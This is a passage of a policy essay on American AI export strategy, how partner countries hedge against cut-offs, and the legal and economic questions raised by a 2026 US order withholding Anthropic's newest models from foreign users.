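Shortly before the first bids were due, Sam Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme risked getting credit for deals that American companies would have made anyway. The first project marketed under it was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already well established. Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to ask each applicant what is blocking a deal and whether federal help would remove the obstacle. They also want the Commerce Department to publish a list of priority countries, chosen from large "swing states" that might otherwise adopt Chinese systems.

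This echoes a recommendation by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that Washington use chips to strike deals with such countries. But Winter-Levy and Tawil recognise that a project that needs government support to go ahead may have no sustainable business case, and that the countries where China is a serious competitor are also the most reluctant to commit to either side. American government branding can add to these problems by giving advocates of sovereign AI (AI that a country controls itself) an obvious target.

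Supporters of the programme emphasise the lasting effects of a sale. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that supplier relationships deepen, switching becomes harder, and the rules built into a system often outlast the contract. The America First Policy Institute expects American standards for using AI to spread along with the technology. On this view, even if a customer would have bought the chips anyway, it is worth persuading them to take American models and security too.

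That is a reasonable case for exporting AI, which Winter-Levy and Tawil also favour, but it doesn't show that federal backing produces more exports or better ones. The Washington Examiner article concedes that American export promotion has a "checkered record". A better reply is in the call for proposals, which gives more weight to markets where American engagement could sway a choice between American technology and an adversary's. But the call also lets the department approve packages for any market, so whether those markets get priority in practice will depend on which deals officials spend their time on. A redundant designation does little harm by itself, but licensing staff who hurry one application through have less time for the others.

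NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* welcomes the programme but warns that Washington will lose deals if it dismisses other countries' right to tax and regulate technology. The assurances that would persuade a cautious government to sign, such as local operation or a promise of uninterrupted service, also weaken a strategy of dependence by reducing what Washington could later threaten.

### Years to use it, or months

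If AI progresses slowly, partners have time to become dependent on US-controlled clouds. Washington can use this leverage sparingly, perhaps to get a partner to tighten its customer checks or keep Chinese equipment out of a data centre. The leverage probably peaks after customers have integrated the service but before good alternatives appear, and it lasts longer if models are hard to copy. If copying is easy, a customer can replace an American model with a similar one, perhaps on the same chips. Washington's remaining leverage then comes from US operation of the machines and the difficulty of moving to another cloud.

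In a fast takeoff, the threat to withhold next year's chips would lose most of its force, while access to the newest models would become more valuable each week. In the health ministry example, if the country relied on AI for so much work that each month without it cost $5 billion instead of $500 million, a 12-month interruption would cost $62 billion, including the move. This assumes that the country had already handed that much work to AI and that its supplier still had spare capacity for foreign customers.

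Bargaining might also take too long. Six months passed between the Gulf announcements of May 2025 and the first large chip approvals, and another eight before the UAE's status changed. A fast takeoff could be over sooner. During one, Washington would mainly want the host to keep the power on and not interfere with the machines, and would have little use for a vote at the United Nations or a gradual shift away from Huawei. If American laboratories needed the site for frontier work, the host could demand a great deal in return for its cooperation.

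Dependence is a better hedge when foreign customers rely on models that run in the United States than when American laboratories rely on a foreign site. The Diffusion Rule's 7% cap on compute in any one middle-tier country would have limited how far American companies could rely on the UAE. With that rule gone, each company decides how much of its computing to put in any one host country.

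## How partners respond by building alternatives

A health ministry that schedules its operations with American models can pay for a back-up in advance in case it is cut off. Whether that is sensible depends largely on how likely its officials think a cut-off is.

### How one cut-off weakens the next threat

In the earlier example, losing the service would cost the country $8 billion: $6 billion for twelve months of disruption and $2 billion to move to a new supplier. Suppose a standby system costs $400 million a year and would shorten the disruption to two months. It would save $5 billion in a cut-off, so it is worth buying if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 8%. Officials who put the chance at 2% would not buy it. If they then see Washington cut off other customers, and they raise their estimate to 10%, they should.

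With the standby in place, a cut-off would cost only $3 billion, so the ministry would concede less to avoid one. But the standby takes time to build, and Washington's threats have meanwhile become more believable. If the ministry sees a 25% chance that Washington will carry out a threat, it should concede at most $2 billion. If the cut-off elsewhere raises that chance to 50%, the limit rises to $4 billion until the standby works, then falls to $1.5 billion. Washington gains leverage for a while but ends up with less than it had at the start, unless the ministry now puts the chance of a cut-off above two thirds.

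Customers who leave also make it easier for others to follow, because their money helps the alternative supplier grow and improve. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe describes this as the case for buying European.

AI progress can have the same effect without any new threat. In the fast-takeoff version of the example, losses are $5 billion a month, so the standby would save $50 billion if it could do the work. It would then be worth buying even at a yearly probability of 0.8%.

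### What governments said and asked for

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone until the order ended 18 days later. Few customers could have come to rely on them. Fable 5 had been out for about 72 hours, according to a British cloud executive quoted in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026), and Anthropic's older models kept working. The order frightened US allies but won no concessions, because the US government was not bargaining with them.

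*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed nobody for the situation but said it would be a mistake not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

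Several governments also asked for their access back. Britain spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The EU held talks with the White House. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos only days before the order (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)). At the G7 summit, delegates discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)).

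President Macron of France sought both access to Anthropic's models and independence from them on the same day. He said that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes him leading talks that Wednesday on how to get the models through trusted partners. A government can want access now and independence later, but the talks suggest that nobody at the summit had a substitute ready. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, saying that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

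In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council lists earlier cut-offs, including Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 and a French judge at the International Criminal Court losing access to American digital services under US sanctions. The Council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software or cloud hosting is unlikely, but still wants European organisations to keep up-to-date assessments of the risk. It also wants public buyers to favour European suppliers and governments to reserve some of their computing power for frontier research.

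Experts outside government disagreed about the remedy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

### How much money and hardware followed

Some programmes cited as responses to the cut-off predate it. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, but Nolan (2026) notes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the Commission had not settled how to finance it. Britain had announced its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April.

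The EU's largest concrete step since June has been to call for bids on up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Public bodies would contribute about €10 billion and private investors are supposed to supply another €20 billion, but only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened on 30 July (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

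If every site opened with 100,000 Blackwell chips, their combined compute would equal about 1.75 million H100s, roughly what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Stan writes that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. But by Li's figures, raw AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in one year. At that rate it doubles about every nine months, so a single doubling spread over several years would leave Europe with a smaller share of the world's compute than it has now.

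On 16 June, France promised €655 million for AI and a common state chatbot meant for around a million public employees (Reuters' *France to invest €655 million in AI, set up common chatbot* (2026)). The existing state assistant was still a trial limited to 10,000 testers, according to French government inspectors in IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026). They also found that the state's digital directorate, government departments and the national employment agency had together committed less than €54 million to AI between 2023 and 2025. The new pledge is twelve times that, although it covers more than AI for civil servants.

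The clearest change of supplier also came from France. Its domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, is replacing data tools from the American company Palantir with ones from the French company ChapsVision, according to *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* (Stanciuc, 2026), published four days after the cut-off. An intelligence service probably doesn't choose a new data system in four days, so the decision is better evidence of existing distrust than of a reaction to the cut-off. It also shows that contracts can change quickly, because the DGSI had renewed Palantir's only six months earlier.

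### What the project counts show

Writing the day after the order ended, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution counted some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects (*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). By August the total was 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

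The difference is not evidence of a reaction to the June cut-off, because the newer count stops at the end of that month. Governments also started fewer projects in the first half of 2026 (41) than in the second half of 2025 (51). The rush towards sovereign AI was already under way, and these figures cannot show whether the cut-off sped it up.

The counts also give very different projects equal weight. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists both a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi and a computing centre at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and those totals combine money already spent with money only announced. Two in five of the countries have just one project.

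### What each hedge costs and leaves exposed

A partner can protect itself in several ways, and the cheaper ones would have been enough in June. The costs here are rough estimates.

| Hedge | Cost | Would it have helped in June 2026? | Remaining dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build its own model | Tens of millions of dollars for a modest one, billions a year at the frontier | For work that a weaker model can do | Foreign chips |
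| Run an open-weight model | Chips, and staff to adapt it | Yes, with some loss of quality | Foreign chips, and foreign developers for new versions |
| Use several suppliers | Extra testing and integration | Yes, because rival American models stayed available | American law, if all the suppliers are American |
| Host American models at home | A premium over ordinary cloud service | No | The American developer and government |
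| Get a contract against cut-offs | Legal work and probably a higher price | It might have brought compensation | The American developer and government |

South Korea's A.X K1 shows what a national model can cost. A group led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or at most 2.7 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $4 million to $8 million. If the final run took 10% to 23% of the compute budget, as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole project needed roughly $20 million to $80 million of compute. But the final run used only around 1% as much computation as xAI's Grok 4.

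A weaker model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model built from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. About 40% of sovereign model projects now start from scratch.

Adapting an open-weight model is usually cheaper. Llama is the most common starting point for government-backed models, although governments in several countries have chosen Chinese ones. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US government does, but the model will fall behind newer ones. Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs argues in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months. If that continues, a government loses little by waiting for the next open model.

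Siemens, the German engineering company, uses American, European and Chinese models, according to Raconteur, and Renault does something similar. Using models from several countries is probably the best value of the five hedges, since it needs neither a national laboratory nor a new data centre. However, a company has to test its software on each model before having to switch.

Countries that host American models at home still depend on the United States. Thales, a French defence company, is working with Google on a "sovereign cloud" for Germany. Such an arrangement can protect data and might give the host some bargaining power, but the French AI and Digital Council warned that hosting on French soil would not prevent an American cut-off. A contract can require a company to give notice or pay compensation, but it cannot authorise the company to disobey its own government. A promise from the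 US government would offer more protection, although the government could break it.

### Why few partners leave

Nearly every hedge depends on foreign chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the sovereign infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* identifies Nvidia as one of the main promoters of AI sovereignty and a beneficiary of it.

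A government that owns its chips and runs an open-weight model is still exposed to a US ban on chip sales, but a ban takes much longer to do harm than a lock-out by an American operator, which gives the government time to respond. Washington therefore has less leverage in a crisis, but it can still influence what its partners buy next.

Europe's alternatives are also tied to American companies. In July Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from Mistral, the French company that many politicians wanted to support after the cut-off (AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026)). The deal gives Mistral revenue and makes Microsoft a little dependent on a European supplier. But European laboratories cannot use the chips that serve Microsoft, and this was one of the French council's concerns about new data centres.

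Many European companies do not want to leave. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable" and that adopting AI quickly mattered more. Volvo and Stellantis have raised concerns too. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would do little to force companies to leave, because it directly affects only public buyers. Nolan reports that about 10% of public buyers' cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard and that the rest would stay open to all suppliers.

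Critics of full independence recommend managed dependence instead, which means choosing where to rely on foreigners and spreading the risk. Späth argues that no state other than the United States or China could secure every layer of AI technology, however much it spent, and that most states don't need a frontier model of their own. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, asked whether a gap of a few percentage points in capability justified an all-out race. Both arguments are much stronger if models stay easy to copy. If the frontier pulls away, AI that was once sufficient may not be enough against a rival with something better, particularly in cyber defence.

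CNAS advises Washington to accept that no country will adopt American technology at every layer, and to make access more predictable. In the ministry's terms, that means bringing the perceived chance of a cut-off back below 8%, so that fewer governments pay for a standby. This is difficult because officials abroad have now seen a cut-off happen.

### The Snowden comparison

Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked files about American surveillance. President Obama tried to reassure Americans by saying that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which implied that it might apply to everyone else. Foreigners started looking for other suppliers, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a "European internet". Kerry sees the same mistake in an order that sorted users by nationality and treated allies as adversaries.

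The Obama administration spent months trying to repair the damage. It declassified documents, appointed independent experts, and in 2014 gave foreigners some new protections. But the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and a third is under review. By that measure, the distrust has lasted 13 years.

The EU has also remained dependent on foreign suppliers, getting more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to official figures that Nolan cites. Kerry gives no figures for the sales that American companies lost after 2013. The affair is good evidence that a shock can cause years of lawsuits and political friction, but weaker evidence that it drives customers away.

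The June cut-off might change behaviour more than Snowden's revelations did. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Snowden exposed a panopticon, while the June order used a chokepoint. Customers can put up with surveillance they never notice, and storing data in Europe seemed to deal with part of that problem. They cannot ignore the loss of a service, and local storage does not restore it. But the order did not last long, and replacing one model is much easier than replacing a cloud provider. A company can also add a second model and keep buying the first, which would maintain American sales but reduce American leverage.

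### Whether alternatives could arrive in time

If AI progresses gradually, partners have time to build alternatives. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or between 2031 and 2033. Even if it misses that date, distrust that lasted as long as it did after the Snowden leaks would sustain funding for most of the 2030s. In that case, each cut-off would do the US lasting harm, and Washington would do well to save it for an emergency.

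The same schedule looks slow beside forecasts of AGI. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and Hassabis's latest window would end in 2029. Negele, Juijn and colleagues also estimated that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. At the twentyfold speed-up Erdil described, that gap would equal 10 to 20 years of ordinary progress.

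If a takeoff lasted only months, partners would not have time to build alternatives and would have to rely on the suppliers, models and chips already in place. Those might keep hospitals and tax offices running, but they would not provide the newest cyber defences, which a government would probably want most. The risk of partners switching to alternatives would then do little to restrain Washington, because the takeoff would be over before they could switch.

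Alternatives that partners had already built could still matter, both to the partners and to others. One gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwells could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, based on the earlier conversion from chips to training. That is more than the training run behind Grok 4. The gigafactory could also run AI agents that do research. Cut-offs that push allies to buy their own machines therefore work against proposals, such as Egan's, to keep the most capable compute under American control.

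## Withholding the strongest models from foreign users

Another hedge is for a government to let its companies sell access to their models worldwide but keep the power to stop foreigners from using the strongest ones. If progress is gradual, the government may never use that power, and the companies keep their sales. If a new model proves dangerous, or valuable enough to decide the competition, the government can withhold it from foreign users. The June 2026 order that prompted partners to look for alternatives was the first test of this hedge.

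### What the option requires

To have this option, a government needs:

- legal authority to stop a company from serving foreign users
- notice of new models, preferably before their release
- a way for the company to tell users apart
- model weights that the people it shuts out cannot steal
- a lead that rivals cannot quickly copy

If a model's weights are not secure, a ban on foreign users would stop paying customers but not spies, who could steal the weights. In June 2026 the US government knew Anthropic's models were coming, because it had helped test their safeguards. But its legal authority to impose a ban was doubtful, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

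### From release to shutdown

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. On 9 June the company released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

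Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other public models could do the same things.

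Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

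The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it covers a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, even one who works for Anthropic.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and asking for a passport at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies build models into their own software, so a request may come from an American firm's system on behalf of a foreign employee. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. LBC reported that, according to Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all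 users in all regions".

### How access came back

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

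Meanwhile, Anthropic was training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

As a result of the talks, Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government tests.

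### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that export law might control: a model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model. The law fits weights best, but they stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop or use a cyberweapon. The June order went further and covered all use, including harmless use.

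Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the law allows the government to withhold models from foreign users. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

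Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model lets rivals distil it. According to the essay, the treatment of object code counts against this argument. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a rival that distils a model gets many of its abilities without reconstructing its code.

BIS had long advised that renting out computing was not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that this advice also covered cloud software. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS power over remote access, suggesting that its supporters thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The November rule covers remote use of chips and servers, so it does not settle whether the government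 had that authority.

Doubtful legal authority may be enough for a short emergency, because a company facing criminal penalties will probably obey first and sue later. It is a weak basis for a year-long ban, since a court might end the ban just as it became important.

### A kill switch, or the only tool available

Many Europeans thought the order was aimed at them. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, did not claim to know the motive, but in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* he compared American control over the models to China's control over magnets. The wording of the order supports the European reading, because it shut out French defenders of hospitals and banks but did nothing about American criminals.

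Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that it was a safety measure, perhaps a mistaken one, and that the government used the only legal tool it had. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, including Americans. When that failed, they needed a law that would work immediately:

- Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat, and they exempt "informational materials".
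- The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to banning a product.
- No agency can recall an AI model in the way that the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug.

Export controls were available, but they apply only to foreigners. In the 1990s the United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

This is the more convincing explanation of the order, because a government that wanted to reserve the models for Americans is unlikely to have asked Anthropic to withdraw them from Americans too. It explains the partial release on 26 June less well, because by then the US government could choose who regained access first, and it chose American organisations.

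Hostility towards Anthropic may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But OpenAI also came under pressure. On 26 June it released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

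The safety explanation should not reassure foreign customers much. Allies could reduce the risk of a cut-off meant to put pressure on them by staying on good terms with Washington, but concessions will not prevent cut-offs that depend on when someone finds a dangerous flaw.

### Narrower ways to hold a model back

Project Glasswing restricts access to vetted institutions. This largely avoids the problem of sorting users, and a few hundred customers are easier to watch for distillation than millions. Partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by June. Anthropic planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*), and a few Indian organisations already had access to Anthropic's Mythos model (Free Press Journal, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). Despite the vetting, a small group of unauthorised users reportedly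 got into Mythos in April (Miller, 2026, *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*).

Foreign partners in such a programme still depend on Washington. According to one account Froman mentions, the June ban began with Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Axios reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. In early July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos, though it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

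President Trump's executive order of 2 June sets up a trusted-partner scheme in which developers may show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

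The White House decided not to publish the detailed rules, which makes it hard for foreign governments to plan around them. When Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) appeared in August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process, so that they would apply similar standards rather than have something imposed on them.

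Delayed release gives defenders a head start before everyone gets access. A delay damages trust less than a recall, because customers have not yet built anything on the model. The delay can also apply to a single ability. In September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A foreign tax office could then use the model for its ordinary work, but a foreign cyber-defence agency would have to wait for the cyber abilities or apply for access to them.

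Keeping a model for internal use prevents outsiders from distilling it, though they might still steal it. The developer gives up sales but can use the model for its own research, which would matter most in a fast takeoff. Staff nationality could still be a problem if the government applied the deemed-export rule to employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They overstate the effect when they conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of these laboratories' engineers, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But losing even a tenth of its engineers could slow a laboratory badly.

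A developer can also withhold what a model discovers. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic (2026)). They will not publish their methods (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), and they have restricted access to the research (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

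In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks affected no system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026), so defenders had less need for a head start.

Foreigners lose little when developers withhold only the method. The US government publicly urged a faster move to newer cryptography without these weaknesses, and a bank in Munich can follow that advice as well as one in Chicago. But a discovery is harder to contain than a model, because another laboratory may make it independently. The two companies' secrecy therefore helps only those who finish moving to the newer cryptography before someone else finds the same weaknesses. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

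### How long rivals take to catch up

The value of withholding a model depends heavily on the copying lag, the time a rival needs to get something equivalent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping foreigners off a model is worth $2 billion a month to the United States until a rival matches it. The ban costs $1 billion a month in lost sales, and cutting users off without warning does a further $3 billion of damage to trust. If the lag is L months and the ban ends when the rival catches up, the net gain in billions of dollars is:

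2L − L − 3 = L − 3

- With a lag of one month, the United States loses $2 billion.
- With a lag of three months, it breaks even.
- With a lag of twelve months, it gains $9 billion.

In a fast takeoff, a lead of weeks could be enough. If each month of exclusive use were worth $20 billion and lost sales rose to $5 billion a month, the ban would pay for itself in six days.

Which models count as equivalent depends on the purpose of the ban. If the aim is to deny attackers a tool, the ban fails once they can get any model that can do the same task. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. By that evidence, there was no lag for the behaviour that prompted the order. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that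 some of the officials involved also came to see the document that caused the alarm as misleading.

Withholding Mythos 5 probably achieved more than withholding Fable 5. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so attackers had no obvious substitute. But it was already limited to a few vetted partners. Fable 5 was far more widely used and had close substitutes, so withholding it hurt trade more while providing less protection.

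Graylin and Rosenwasser think denial will usually fail because Chinese developers now copy too quickly. They cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised that users anywhere could download it. Z.ai must have started developing the model before the order. The release shows that a competitor was ready to take customers, but not that its model matched Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. This share measures popularity, which depends on price as well as ability.

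A ban can lengthen rivals' lag if they are copying the model by distillation, which means training on its answers. It does much less if they catch up through their own research, and it doesn't stop them from stealing the weights. A ban works best if it starts before release. Anyone who collected answers from Fable 5 during its first three days still had them after the shutdown.

Other policies, such as selling advanced chips to China, can shorten the lag again, because a Chinese laboratory with more good chips needs less time to match whatever the United States withholds. Dean Ball called the June order "cartoonish" because the same administration favoured selling such chips to China while barring Britons from the best American models.

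### The cost of using the power without warning

Being able to withhold models from foreign users has far fewer drawbacks than actually withholding them. The government needs skilled testers, an agreed procedure and a settled legal basis, all of which are useful even if it never withholds anything. Allowing foreign access is also safer if the government can end it later, as the real-options reasoning discussed earlier implies.

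Using the power once may also have made developers more cooperative. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. Developers therefore have a strong reason to follow that route, although the executive order does not require it.

Much of the damage in June came from how the government used the power. Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The government had published no criteria and made no exception for allied defenders. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank in Washington, argues that the decision hurt the people who protect computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground.

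A government may sometimes have to cut off access without warning, because a month's notice would let a rival collect as many answers from the model as possible, or let an attacker exploit the flaw. But it can still publish the rules for cut-offs in advance. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce what standards it had applied, what would end the ban and who would decide. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a technical threshold under an existing holding category in its control list, so that every developer would know which models concern the government.

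The government could also approve allied hospitals, banks and cyber-defence agencies for access in advance, and require developers to try blocking a dangerous ability before shutting down a whole model. Anthropic's new classifier did roughly that, and it helped to end the dispute. If such preparations cut the damage to trust in the earlier example from $3 billion to $1 billion, the ban would break even when rivals were one month behind instead of three, so it would be worth using even against fairly quick rivals.

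In a fast takeoff, the government would find it harder to learn about the strongest models than to cut off customers. The 30-day preview is voluntary and comes before a release, but a developer that uses its best model only for its own research might never plan to release it. Officials could then learn of the model too late to protect its weights or decide which allies should have access.

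## Releasing American open-weight models

An American developer can publish a model's weights to guarantee that no government will ever cut foreign customers off from it. After the shutdown of June 2026, that guarantee is quite valuable. Publishing the weights also permanently gives up the power to withhold the model.

### Why people choose open weights

Users of an open-weight model pay its developer nothing. They can run the model on their own chips or pay any company that hosts it, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) explains. The savings can be large. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. The figures are from the autumn report of Hugging Face,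 the main site for sharing open models, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

Users can also keep their data on their own machines, and small models work without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers with no signal who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone.

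Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular job or language. This matters most for languages with too few speakers to interest a large company. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

When people adapt an open-weight model or build tools for it, the original becomes more attractive to the next user. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. People have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

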